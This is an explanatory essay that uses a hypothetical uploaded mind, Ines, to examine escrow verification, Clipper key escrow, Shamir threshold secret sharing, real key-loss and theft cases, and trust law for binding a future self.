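Escrow companies sell checks of deposited software that vary in thoroughness. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* offers a simple file listing for $295, and for $1,095 an engineer also reviews the documentation, the code and the outside software it depends on. Escode's *Deposit Review* describes a check in which staff unlock the files, scan them for viruses and confirm that they open. Iron Mountain's most basic check is an inventory. At a higher level, it compiles the code and compares the result with the customer's working program, and at the highest level it fully tests whether the software functions. For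 Escode's *Independent Build Verification*, staff rebuild the application in a new environment without the developer's help.

Escrow London's template describes two tests. The "File Integrity Test" checks that the agent can access the files and that they contain no viruses. The "Verification Test" is a more thorough test that the parties agree on. The parties accept that neither test guarantees a usable product.

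File checks would give Ines some assurance that her copy is intact. The agent could compute a short digital fingerprint of the copy at deposit and again every year, and any change would reveal damage. This works even if the file is encrypted. A technician could also compare the copy with the original bit by bit while she was paused for copying.

Neither check can detect what the copying process left out. Suppose Ines keeps ten years of memories on an outside server, and the copy contains only a link to them. The file will pass inspection every year, but the restored Ines will lack those memories.

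Finding a gap like that may require running the copy, which wakes a person. She has all of Ines's memories up to the moment of copying, and she may realise that she is being run only for a fifteen-minute test. Escrow London's template lets the agent upload deposits to a virtual server for testing and subcontract any of its duties. These clauses are unremarkable for accounting software, but for Ines they could let a subcontractor she has never met wake her as part of a storage check.

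Ines could agree to something much narrower. Before the edit, she makes the copy and consents in writing to a single fifteen-minute run on a machine with no network connection. She asks the questions herself while a technician operates the machine. She knows the right answers and can avoid subjects she doesn't want the technician to hear about. If the copy can't remember her first job, she finds the missing files and makes a new copy. She edits herself only after a copy passes. The run doesn't change the deposited file, so an Ines restored from it would not remember the test.

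Deciding what happens to the test copy at the end is harder. Ines can agree in advance that the technician will switch the copy off, but the copy may feel differently in the fourteenth minute. Saving her state would be gentler than deleting it. The technician could instead replay one second of recorded experience and compare the result with what happened in the original. That would confirm that the program runs, but it would not test any memory that Ines didn't use in that second.

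The test needs to come before the edit because a fault is much easier to fix while the original still exists. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has an escrow scheme for the records of the companies that register them. When it introduced stricter checks in 2022, the companies complained that error notices did not identify the faulty records, and ICANN (2022) extended the grace period for repairs until further notice. Those companies still had their own records to correct, but nobody can make a fresh copy of the earlier Ines once she has edited herself.

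Later tests don't need to involve Ines. When the agent buys new machines, it can test them with another program whose correct output it knows.

### Clipper and the divided key

An escrow agent can't run a copy it can't open. In key escrow, the agent holds only a key, and the encrypted content is stored elsewhere. The US government tried to introduce key escrow for telephone calls with the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993 and adopted as a voluntary standard in February 1994. The chip would encrypt calls strongly enough to stop eavesdroppers, but the government could still listen when it had legal authority for a wiretap.

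Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, gave a detailed account of the system in 1994. Dorothy Denning was a computer scientist who had reviewed it from outside, and Miles Smid managed the programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each chip had its own 80-bit device key, K. While programming the chip, a computer generated a random component, A, and calculated a second component, B:

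B = K ⊕ A

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Combining the components recovers the key, because A ⊕ B = K. If the key began 1010 and the random component began 0110, the second component would begin 1100. Someone with only the second component would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key would fit some value of the random component.

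NIST kept one component of the key and the Treasury kept the other. Recovering the key required both components, whereas a threshold scheme can tolerate a missing holder. Each agency therefore kept four copies of its component, divided between two storage sites.

During a call, the two telephones set up a temporary key. Each chip also transmitted an access field containing its identity number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted under the device key. Police who intercepted the call needed a decryption machine, which first read the identity number. They then sent both agencies a certificate stating who was investigating, the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration, the chip involved, and the machine's serial number. A government lawyer had to confirm that the wiretap was authorised.

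Officers from both agencies carried their components to the police, checked the machine's serial number and loaded the disks. The machine combined the components, recovered the temporary key and decrypted the call. When the authorisation ended, the police had to erase the device key and send proof to both agencies. If no proof arrived, the agencies would alert the Department of Justice. The department was also to audit the system periodically.

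Denning and Smid defend this system on the grounds that no individual has enough power to abuse it. The escrow officers could not decrypt calls, the people who programmed chips could not act as escrow officers, and nobody ever needed to see a key. They acknowledge that audits only catch misconduct afterwards, but consider them a strong deterrent. The defence is convincing against one corrupt employee but less so against a government that wants to misuse its own system, since both agencies belonged to the executive branch. Denning and Smid also say they are not assessing how well the safeguards work. The procedure had no track record when they wrote, because the agencies had not yet released any operational key components.

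Clipper's link between a message and its escrowed key was weak. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls discovering that about 65,000 tries would produce a fake access field that other chips accepted but the police couldn't use. He thinks Clipper would have failed even without this flaw, because a growing database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target and the scheme required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. The government had given up by the end of the 1990s.

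Critics also objected to the word "escrow". In an ordinary escrow, the parties choose an agent to protect both of them. Clipper's users did not choose the agencies and could not ask for their own keys, which were available only for authorised wiretaps. The deposit existed mainly for the government's benefit. Ines could face the same problem if the company that hosted her demanded a copy of her key "in escrow" so that it could inspect her, because the double-locked safes and careful audits would then protect the company's access to her mind.

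Ines could benefit from using this design for her own purposes. A storage company could keep her encrypted copy while two agents each held one component of the key. The storage company couldn't read the copy, neither agent could unlock it alone, and the two agents together would have nothing to run without the file. The serial number check would also let the agents refuse to load their components into any machine that Ines had not approved. A court could still order private agents to hand over the key.

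Clipper's rule about erasing keys would help Ines much less. Erasing a device key stops the police from decrypting later calls, but someone who has already decrypted Ines's copy no longer needs the key. Unless the approved machine prevents copying, the agents lose control of her the first time they release the key.

### Writing Ines's release conditions

Suppose that in her first draft, Ines tells the agent to release the copy if she "no longer cares" about her friends. The edit is meant to make her stop caring, so the condition would be met on the day of the edit. She needs to decide which consequence of not caring she would regard as a mistake, then choose an event that would reveal it.

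| Draft condition | What the agent can check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ines misses three monthly check-ins | Whether her signed messages arrived | A broken transmitter looks like a death, while a healthy but indifferent Ines checks in on time |
| Ines asks for the copy | Her signature | Somebody may have stolen her key or threatened her |
| Two doctors certify that she can't make decisions | Whether the certificates are genuine | The edited Ines reasons well, so honest doctors would not sign |
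| A named friend reports an emergency and she does not reply within seven days | The friend's sworn notice, a hospital or court record, and whether she replied | A polite but useless reply counts as a reply |
| Ines no longer cares about her friends | Nothing directly | Somebody has to judge her motives, and the edit was supposed to change them |

A missed check-in is a sensible trigger for accidents, since it works much like a software company's failure to answer its post. The trigger based on the friend's emergency comes closest to what Ines fears. It follows the advice Raymond reports about bankruptcy, replacing a general condition with something people can observe. But missed maintenance was a good trigger for the software customer because the customer wanted maintenance. Ines wanted her friend to get help, and a letter sent in reply may offer no help.

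The objection period makes this worse. Baldia advises depositors to insist on a chance to correct a failure before the agent releases anything. If the edited Ines has that chance, the agent will warn her, and she can cancel the release by sending her friend a short, polite note. If she doesn't, a lost letter could end her life.

Ines could reduce both risks by letting the friend's notice trigger only a consultation with her earlier self, and requiring stronger evidence for reversion. A false alarm would then wake the earlier Ines unnecessarily, which has its own drawbacks, but the edited Ines would survive it.

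Ines should also change the rule about silence. A software escrow agent can treat silence as consent because a company that doesn't answer has probably closed. But Ines's silence might mean either that her machine has been destroyed, and she would want the copy restored, or that she has paused herself for a year. The contract should bar the agent from restoring the copy until it has checked whether her machine still exists and holds her current state.

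Ines also can't adopt the usual timetable, because even an undisputed release may take four weeks under Escrow London's template, and her friend may need help in days. Baldia suggests shorter deadlines for critical software and a right to seek an urgent court order. Ines could allow three days for objections to a consultation and sixty for objections to a reversion, since a mistaken reversion would do far more harm.

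Suppose all of this works. The friend sends a sworn notice with a hospital record, seven days pass without a reply, and the two agents unlock the copy on the approved machine. The earlier Ines reads the letter and asks to be restored. The edited Ines objects, and the dispute goes to arbitration. Under a clause like Escrow London's, the arbitrator would ask whether the friend sent the notice and whether Ines answered it, and could settle both from the documents in an afternoon. The arbitrator would not consider whether the edited Ines should lose her life over an unanswered notice, and the standard contract gives the agent no authority to consider it either.

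## Splitting the power to restore among several parties

Ines could let a panel decide whether to restore her. She would divide the key to her undo copy among five people so that any three of them, but no fewer, could open the copy. The panel could weigh questions that an escrow agent has no authority to consider.

Unlike the Clipper chip's divided key, a threshold scheme works even if some holders have died, quarrelled or lost their part. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduces the idea with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no five, to be able to open a cabinet. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Even Ines's small panel would need ten locks and six keys each. Shamir's scheme avoids this by using simple algebra instead of padlocks.

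### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

Shamir's method hides the secret where a curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point on the curve. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so if three holders must cooperate, the curve is a parabola.

Suppose Ines's key is the number 42. She picks two more numbers at random, 7 and 3, and writes

f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

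Ines works modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. Any prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders will do. The first three holders receive f(1) = 52, f(2) = 68 and f(3) = 90. The fourth receives 21, the remainder of f(4) = 118, and the fifth receives 55, the remainder of f(5) = 152. Ines then destroys the formula.

The first three holders can recover the key by calculating

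3·52 − 3·68 + 90 = 42

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which holders take part. Holders 3, 4 and 5 would instead use 10, −15 and 6 and get 10·90 − 15·21 + 6·55 = 915, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97.

Suppose that only holders 1 and 2 conspire. Since 3·52 − 3·68 is −48, they know that the secret is the third share minus 48. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 96, with equal probability. If it is 90, the secret is 42, and if it is 91, the secret is 43. Every possible secret matches exactly one possible third share, so their two shares contain no information about the secret, and a faster computer wouldn't help them.

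The same method works for a real key, which might have 78 digits. Ines would split only the key. The encrypted undo copy could stay with a storage company, as it would if she used two escrow agents.

### Checking, renewing and using the shares

A holder can't tell whether a share is correct just by looking at it. If Ines's software garbled the second share, the error might go unnoticed until the panel tried to open her copy. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe in *REACTIVE* how it works in electronic elections, where several trustees share the key that decrypts the votes.

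In Ines's case, she would publish g^42, g^7 and g^3. Here g is a public number in a system of arithmetic where raising a number to a power is easy but working out which power somebody used is impractical. (With numbers as small as these, anyone could find the power by trial and error.) Holder 2 then checks that

g^68 = g^42 · (g^7)² · (g^3)⁴

The exponents on the right add up to 42 + 14 + 12 = 68, so a wrong share would fail the test. The panel could use the same test during a restoration to catch a member who submitted a false share. The published numbers weaken the secrecy somewhat, because a large enough quantum computer could work back from g^42 to 42, whereas no computer can extract the secret from two ordinary Shamir shares.

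Thieves could also collect shares slowly, perhaps one every few years. To stop them, the holders can periodically add to their shares a new set whose secret is zero. Suppose they use 9x + 2x², which adds 11, 26 and 45 to the first three shares. Modulo 97, the updated shares are 63, 94 and 38, and 3·63 − 3·94 + 38 still gives 42. A thief who stole 52 and 68 before the change and 38 afterwards would get 87. The defense works only if the holders erase their old shares, and nobody can prove that they have.

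Holders can refresh their shares without anyone learning the key. Benaloh and colleagues also describe protocols for leaving a holder out of a refresh and for adding a new holder. Ines's panel could therefore replace a member who died, even if the edited Ines no longer wanted to help.

Ines doesn't need to know the key either, so a thief who copied her memories wouldn't get it. Each panel member can choose a secret number, divide it into shares for the other members and publish a matching public number. The panel's key is the sum of the secret numbers, which nobody calculates. Benaloh and colleagues found a flaw in one published version of this procedure. A dishonest member with enough allies could wait to see the other public numbers, then choose one that made the total match a key only that member knew. Requiring all members to prove that they know the secret behind their own public number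 prevents this.

When the panel finally uses its key, threshold decryption avoids assembling it in one place. Ines encrypts her undo copy with an ordinary file key, then encrypts the file key so that only the panel can recover it. The result includes a number c, and unlocking it requires c^42. Holders 1, 2 and 3 calculate c^52, c^68 and c^90 on their own machines and send in the answers. Combining these with the same multipliers as before gives

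(c^52)³ · (c^68)⁻³ · c^90 = c^42

Nobody has revealed a share, and the number 42 has not appeared on any machine. But the full file key does appear on the machine that opens Ines's copy. Threshold decryption would help her more if she stored several things under separate file keys, such as an undo copy and a private letter to the panel. The members could then open the letter without exposing the copy.

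### Loss against misuse

Suppose that each of five holders has a 10% chance of losing their share, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the panel loses the key if at least three shares disappear. The probability is

10·0.1³·0.9² + 5·0.1⁴·0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%. If each holder instead has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the probability that at least three are corrupt is the same. Other rules reduce one risk by increasing the other.

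| Holders who must agree | Chance of losing the key | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

A bare majority makes sense if loss and corruption are equally likely and equally bad. If Ines thinks her friends are forgetful but honest, each with a 10% chance of loss and a 1% chance of corruption, a 2-of-5 rule does better. Under that rule, the chance of losing the key would be about 0.05%, and the chance of misuse about 0.1%.

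Nobody really knows these probabilities. At ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), the internet pioneer Steve Crocker pointed out that the people running the internet's root key had a decade of experience with absent keyholders but no data for estimating the chance of collusion. He had once tried to work out how many holders such a system would need, and found that the protection people might want required "enormously bigger" numbers. The 10% example supports this, since Ines would need 23 holders, any 12 of whom could open the copy, to bring both risks below one in a million under majority rule, and few people have that many friends they would trust with this.

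The calculation also assumes that the holders fail independently, but a flood, a court order or a bug in shared software could affect all five at once.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held its 2025 election for directors and officers on Helios, an online voting system. Three members of the election committee served as trustees, each holding part of the key needed to decrypt the results, and the association chose to require all three parts. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's explanation that this prevented any two trustees from colluding to read the votes or determine the outcome.

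One of the three trustees, Moti Yung, lost his key in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two keys were useless without it, so nobody could compute the outcome of the vote, and a second vote opened on November 21 (IACR, 2025).

Benaloh and colleagues had already described this weakness, calling the Helios design even more fragile than a single key because losing any one of several keys stops the count. They also described a simple remedy in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then have all three keys between them.

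For the second vote, the IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule. If each trustee had a 10% chance of losing a key, the change would reduce the risk of failure from 27% to 2.8%. But it would also let two dishonest trustees read the votes, which the original design had ruled out. The change was still sensible because the association had just seen how easily an expert could lose a key and had no similar evidence of collusion.

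The IACR could ask its members to vote again. If Ines's panel loses its key, the earlier Ines is gone.

### Seven recovery shares for the internet's root key

ICANN's system for the internet's root key has a more forgiving rule. Computers use the root key to verify other keys, which they then use to check the internet's address records. ICANN keeps the root key in special hardware at two guarded sites in California and Virginia, and uses it at public ceremonies every three months. ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023) explains that each ceremony requires at least a dozen people and lasts three to eight hours.

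If all of this hardware failed, staff would need an encrypted backup. Seven volunteers around the world hold shares of the key that decrypts it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows any five of them to recover that key, while ordinary use of the hardware requires three of seven officers. IANA is the part of ICANN's organisation that manages the root key. The policy bars anyone affiliated with ICANN or the company Verisign from holding a recovery share. If each volunteer independently had a 10% chance of losing their share and a 10% chance of being willing to misuse it, the 5-of-7 rule would lose the key 2.6% of the time but allow misuse only 0.02% of the time.

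Nobody had yet needed the recovery shares when one of the volunteers, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, told the workshop that Kaminsky had kept the location of his share secret, as his role required, even from his family. Davies said that after months of probate and detective work, they flew to New York, had a bank drill open his safe deposit box, and found the share still sealed in the bag he had received in 2010.

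The system could have kept working without that share. Davies wanted it back partly because replacing the whole set would require all seven holders to meet, which was impractical during the pandemic. He proposed collecting emergency contacts for every volunteer and testing the shares every five to ten years, since smart cards wear out. Crocker suggested recording where each volunteer kept their share and splitting that record too, so that several people would have to cooperate to read it.

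Davies also questioned whether the arrangement was useful. ICANN stored the encrypted backups in the same buildings as the hardware they were supposed to replace, so a disaster that destroyed one might well destroy the other. Dividing a key among people on several continents gives little protection if the backup it decrypts is lost along with the original.

Panels also lose more members than their founders might expect. Only three of the original seven recovery holders remain on IANA's list of current volunteers, *Trusted Community Representatives*. Ines would have to expect similar turnover if she wanted her panel to last even fifteen years.

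### Honest approvers, false screen

On February 21, 2025, several employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what they thought was a routine transfer between the company's wallets. The transaction allowed North Korean hackers to take about $1.5 billion, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that it had valid signatures from three of the wallet's six signers.

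Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the theft to Safe{Wallet}, an outside service that Bybit used to collect approvals. The hackers tricked one of the service's developers, took over his workstation and used it to reach Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account. They then altered the web page that Bybit's employees would see, so that it showed the expected destination while the signers approved a transaction that gave the hackers control of the wallet. The hackers didn't need to steal the signers' keys or bribe anyone.

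Requiring five or six signatures would probably have made little difference, because the same false page would have fooled the extra signers. The Wilson Center lists measures that might have prevented the theft, including simulating the transaction before signing it, checking the raw data outside the usual web page, and delaying large withdrawals.

Election trustees have the same problem. In Franklin County, Idaho, citizens acted as trustees for part of the 2022 general election, but Benaloh and colleagues found that they had little real power. The citizens used devices and software that others had supplied, and the election administrator kept those devices in safes that also held backup copies of the keys. The administrator therefore had everything needed to decrypt the votes, even though control was nominally shared. Benaloh and colleagues observe that organisers have a strong incentive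 to keep such copies, since they would take most of the blame if a volunteer lost a key and ruined an election.

Cloud backup services can require several people's approval without dividing a key. When an employee asks to restore a backup, the service notifies a group of approvers, and its software allows the restoration once enough of them agree. This stops someone who hijacks one account from restoring company files, and the service can easily replace an approver who leaves. But the provider's software counts the approvals, so anyone who controls that software may be able to ignore them. Ines could use this kind of approval as an additional check, but it would not protect her from the provider as a divided key would.

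### A panel for Ines

Ines might choose a panel of two old friends, a lawyer, a psychologist and a retired judge. The friends know what she cared about before the edit, but they may simply want the old Ines back. The others have less at stake. After a year, the edited Ines could use a refresh to transfer the judge's seat to someone from her new life, since nobody else on the panel would be from it.

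She needs two keys so that a reversion takes more votes than a consultation. Any three members can use the first key to open the undo copy for a consultation. A reversion also requires the second key, which takes four members to use and controls a device that can pause the edited Ines and save her current state. This technically enforces the higher threshold for reversion, as long as the edited Ines runs on a machine connected to the device.

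If each member has a 10% chance of failure, the panel would lose the second key 8.1% of the time. That is a high risk, but a wrongful reversion would take away Ines's current life, while being unable to revert would leave it as it is, with the earlier self still available for advice.

The arrangements begin before the edit:

1. The members create both keys jointly, using devices and software from different suppliers.
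2. Ines encrypts the undo copy and gives duplicates to two storage companies in different places. Neither company holds a key share.
3. Three members decrypt a harmless test message. They repeat the test every year with different combinations of members, and then everyone refreshes their shares.
4. Each member names an emergency contact and a substitute. The panel splits the record of where everyone keeps their shares, as Crocker suggested.

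When her friend's letter arrives, the lawyer sends it to every member along with the evidence. Each member phones the friend and the edited Ines separately. Before approving the request, they check on their own devices which file they are unlocking, which machine will receive it and whether it is for a consultation or a reversion. They then wait three days. The delay could be hard on a friend in trouble, but it gives members a chance to warn each other about a mistake, which Bybit's signers didn't have.

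If the friend who wrote the letter is also on the panel, she shouldn't vote. Without a substitute, three of the remaining four members would have to agree, and the chance that too few of them had usable shares would rise from 0.9% to 5.2%. Her substitute should therefore take over her share, and the shares should then be refreshed again.

### Judgment, collusion and an open copy

Any three members of this panel can open Ines's copy without telling the other two, if they can also obtain the encrypted file. Ordinary threshold decryption leaves no record that they met. Benaloh and colleagues propose keeping election keys inside secure hardware that signs a log of every decryption, which an outside auditor could then check. They acknowledge that such hardware has had many security flaws, and that restoring some devices to an earlier state can let someone use a key without leaving a trace. Even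 with a perfect log, Ines would only learn afterwards that someone had woken her earlier self.

Three members can also make the copy permanently unreadable by destroying their shares. The edited Ines knows who the members are, unless she asked the lawyer to choose some of them without telling her. She has years to explain to them, sincerely, that she is happy and the old copy frightens her. Hidden members would be harder to lobby, but she would have to trust people she had never met to decide whether her life should end.

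The panel, like a pair of escrow agents, loses control of the copy once it opens the file on a machine that allows copying. Refreshing the shares does not secure an unencrypted duplicate. Even if the machine blocked attempts to export her, the panel would have to trust its manufacturer. Christiano's encrypted environment would protect her better if anyone could make it fast enough to use.

The panel could also follow every step and decide badly. Benaloh and colleagues complain that election trustees often become "automata who just push the buttons they are told to". Ines's members might do the same if the lawyer sends them a confident recommendation. They might also think hard but each answer a different question. One friend could approve a reversion because the letter writer needs help, and the other because she misses Ines. The lawyer could approve because Ines's instructions seem to require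 it, and the judge because the earlier self asked to come back. Only the psychologist, who has spoken to the edited Ines and thinks she is doing well, might refuse, but the four valid approvals would be enough for the device to pause her.

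## Trustees and trust protectors: binding a future self

The members of Ines's panel could approve a reversion for four different reasons because she had never specified the question they were supposed to answer. She could specify it in a trust, where one party holds something for another's benefit on written terms. A court can overrule or replace a holder who ignores those terms.

### Who owns what in a trust

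A trust begins when a settlor transfers property to a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary. Suppose a grandmother leaves $50,000 in trust for her grandson's education and names a bank as trustee. *Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead* (Levenberg, 2011) explains that ownership then splits in two. The bank has legal title and manages the money, while the grandson has equitable title, which lets him enforce the trust against the bank.

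The bank's duties are fiduciary, so it must put the grandson's interests ahead of its own. It has to follow the grandmother's terms, invest carefully, keep records and tell the grandson what it is doing. Unlike an escrow agent, it may also have discretion to decide, for instance, whether a year in Paris counts as education. Courts seldom interfere with that discretion unless the trustee abuses it.

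A settlor can cancel a revocable trust and take the property back, but she can't cancel an irrevocable one on her own. In Ines's trust, the earlier self would be the settlor and the edited self the beneficiary. A revocable trust would be useless after the edit, because the edited Ines would claim the settlor's right to cancel it. *Do Zombies Pay Taxes?*, an article for estate planners on clients who arrange to be frozen, describes a trust that the client can revoke during life and that becomes irrevocable at legal death. Ines's trust could become irrevocable when the edit begins, leaving her free to change her mind until then.

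A trustee holds property, and a saved mind may not be property. Levenberg discusses *Davis v. Davis*, a divorce case in which the Tennessee Supreme Court decided that a couple's frozen embryos were neither persons nor property but deserved special respect because of their potential for life. In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos are children under the state's wrongful death law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024), lawyers who plan for cryonics are still working out what the ruling could mean for their clients. Ines could avoid the question of whether a saved mind is property by giving the trustee only the key, the storage contracts and the money to pay for them.

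The duty of loyalty is harder to apply, because the edited Ines is content and sincerely believes that restoring the copy would harm her. A trustee who owes loyalty only to her therefore has a good reason never to restore it. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, partly addresses this problem because it defines beneficiaries' interests by the terms of the trust rather than by what they currently want. Ines could write into the trust that her future self has an interest in being able to recover her old attachments.

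Ines could also name her stored earlier self as a second beneficiary, with a right to money and help if woken. The trustee would then have to be impartial between the two selves, which is closer to what Ines wants than loyalty to whichever self is awake. Smolensky argues in the *Hofstra Law Review* that even the dead can hold legal rights, although they can't make choices as events unfold. The stored Ines has a better claim to rights than the dead do, since someone could wake her and ask what she wants.

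### Self-settled trusts and the creditors' rule

Trust law can already protect beneficiaries from their own decisions. A guide from the Colorado Bar Association (2019) defines a spendthrift clause as one that stops a beneficiary from signing away her interest and her creditors from seizing it. If the grandmother includes one, her grandson can't pledge next year's payments to a casino, and the casino can't collect from the bank. *Danger Creditor Claims* (2025) notes that the Uniform Trust Code supports this protection when somebody other than the beneficiary funds the trust.

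Ines would fund her own trust, which makes it self-settled, and traditionally a self-settled trust doesn't protect assets from the creditors of the person who funded it, the settlor. Under Section 505 of the Uniform Trust Code, in the version on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 505* page, a creditor or assignee of the settlor can reach the most that the trustee could distribute to her or for her benefit, with or without a spendthrift clause. Suppose Ines's trust holds $100,000. If the trustee may spend all of it on her, her creditors can take all of it, even if the trustee has never paid her anything. They can reach only the yearly income of $4,000 if that is all the trustee may spend on her.

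The rule is meant to be fair to lenders. The grandson's creditors lose nothing when his grandmother ties up money that was never his. But someone who ties up his own savings and keeps living off them leaves his creditors to bear the loss.

The reason for the rule doesn't apply to Ines, because she wants protection from her own later decisions and no lender is worse off if she can't delete a file. But the rule's wording still covers her. The edited Ines could transfer her interest in the trust to a new friend, who as her assignee could then claim whatever the trustee might have given her. She could also borrow from the friend, refuse to repay, and let the friend seize the money that pays for storage.

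A rule suited to digital minds would let genuine lenders collect but would disregard transfers meant only to break the trust. Until such a rule exists, Ines could bar the trustee from ever giving her the key or the storage money. Better still, one of her old friends could pay for the storage, because section 505 doesn't give creditors access to money that the beneficiary never owned.

Some states would let her fund the trust herself. The Colorado guide lists Alaska, Delaware, Rhode Island, Nevada, Utah and South Dakota as states that permit self-settled asset protection trusts, and others have since done the same. The trust generally has to be irrevocable. Even in Utah, *Creditor's claim against settlor* (Utah Legislature, 2025) leaves a revocable trust open to creditors while the settlor is alive.

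The outcome is less certain when the settlor lives in a state that rejects these trusts. Karibjanian, Nenno and Rubin (2017), in *The Uniform Voidable Transactions Act*, argue that creditors cannot undo a transfer to such a trust merely because the settlor lives there. Ines might run on machines in three states at once, so lawyers would first have to agree on where she lives.

### Revival trusts

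The closest existing device to Ines's trust is the revival trust, which is used in cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope of reviving them. The trust keeps a frozen client's money until they are revived. Greenleaf Trust's *What's the purpose of a revival trust* extends the idea to clients who leave a "mind file", a detailed record from which future software might build a conscious version of them. As in Ines's case, the settlor and the eventual beneficiary are meant to be the same person.

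Cryptography alone isn't enough. *Ensuring Your Second Life with Bitcoin* concludes that a legal trust is still necessary because there is no way to prove cryptographically that somebody has come back to life. A person has to examine the revived client and decide whether that has happened.

Mark House, an Arizona estate lawyer who told Bloomberg Government he had worked with about 100 cryonics clients, gives this decision to a trust protector, an outsider with powers over the trust. Peggy Hoyt, a Florida estate planner, makes her clients write down what they would count as revival. Some accept only waking as the same person with every memory intact, while others would accept a clone or an upload with no body. Ines would have to define a mistaken edit just as explicitly.

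Hoyt thinks the revived person is legally the settlor. House thinks the law would treat them as someone new, partly because he believes people can't be beneficiaries of their own trusts. That belief is too broad, since self-settled trusts exist. *Do Zombies Pay Taxes?* gives a better reason for House's conclusion. The tax authorities would probably reject any claim that a frozen client had never died, so the paper advises planners to assume that the revived client will be a different person in law. No court has had to decide the question, because nobody has been revived.

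Ines's position is harder than that of a frozen client, whose death certificate separates the two stages of her life and who can't interfere with the trust in between. The edited Ines has no such certificate and is awake from the first day, with the settlor's name, memories and bank account, and she can hire a lawyer to attack the trust.

### Can the edited Ines end the trust?

Suppose she asks the trustee to end the trust and give her the key so she can delete the copy. English and American courts have ruled in opposite ways on requests like this.

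In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a man had left stock in trust for his great-nephew, Daniel Vautier, with the dividends to accumulate until Vautier received everything at 25. Vautier came of age at 21, asked for the stock immediately, and won. Nobody else had a claim to it, so the delay protected only him, and as an adult he didn't need that protection. Under the broader rule named after the case, adult beneficiaries of sound mind can end a trust if together they are entitled to everything in it.

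*Claflin v Claflin* (1889) had similar facts and the opposite result. A Massachusetts father left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son sued for all of it before he was 25. The court refused because a man could give away his property on whatever lawful terms he chose, and the son had received no more than the father gave. American courts later held that beneficiaries can't end a trust early if doing so would defeat a material purpose of the settlor.

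If the edited Ines is the only beneficiary, she wins under *Saunders* because she is an adult and reasons well. Under *Claflin* she appears to lose, because the trust exists to protect the copy from a contented edited self.

But the father in *Claflin* was dead. Under the Uniform Trust Code's standard rule, a living settlor and all the beneficiaries can together end an irrevocable trust, even if this defeats its purpose. If the edited Ines is legally the settlor as well as the only beneficiary, she can end the trust alone. The trust therefore survives if House is right that the settlor no longer exists, but if Hoyt is right, it lasts only until the edited Ines asks to end it.

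House's view saves the trust but makes it harder to defend, because if the edited Ines is a new person, the earlier Ines was setting terms for another adult's life. *Claflin* allowed a father to make his son wait for money, but letting him replace the son with someone he preferred would go much further.

Ines can improve her chances under either rule by adding beneficiaries, since all of them must agree to end the trust. Estate planners already do this for cryonics clients. Dedon suggests letting descendants use a family beach house or receive capped payments, which weakens any claim that the trust has no beneficiary. Ines could have the trust pay an old friend a small amount each year, though the edited Ines might still persuade or pay the friend to agree to end it.

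If the stored Ines were a beneficiary, her consent would be harder to get, because she can't agree to anything unless someone wakes her. Levenberg proposes that courts treat a frozen person like a child not yet conceived. Such a child can't be a trust's only beneficiary, but if someone challenges the trust, the court must appoint a representative to defend the child's possible interest. A representative for the stored Ines could refuse consent on her behalf. Levenberg concedes that no one has yet tried this argument, and that opponents would point out that children are born all the time, while nobody has come back from cryonic storage. This objection would be weaker for digital minds if restoring them were routine.

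### Trust protectors

The trustee could go out of business, become friendly with the edited Ines, or turn so cautious that it never acts. A trust protector can usually remove and replace such a trustee, amend the trust's terms, and veto distributions. Ines's protector might dismiss a trustee who had started taking advice from the edited Ines, update storage instructions that refer to obsolete machines, or block a release of the copy. But a protector who can amend anything can also remove the safeguard, so Ines should rule out any amendment that would allow early deletion or give the edited self control of the key.

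Lawyers disagree about whether protectors owe fiduciary duties. Some say they don't, because a protector is a trusted friend with a personal power, which he may use or not as long as he is honest. They add that duties would expose such friends to lawsuits, and many would refuse the job. Others object that a protector with no duties could remove an honest trustee on a whim, or ignore a letter from someone in trouble, and nobody could complain. This objection has more weight for Ines than for an ordinary family, because her protector may have to act against the wishes of the only person watching.

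Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model law from 2017, someone with power over a trust is a "trust director" and generally owes the same duties as a trustee in a similar position. A trustee must take reasonable steps to carry out the director's instructions unless doing so would be wilful misconduct. If Ines's protector had the power to release the copy and foolishly ordered its release, the trustee would usually have to obey.

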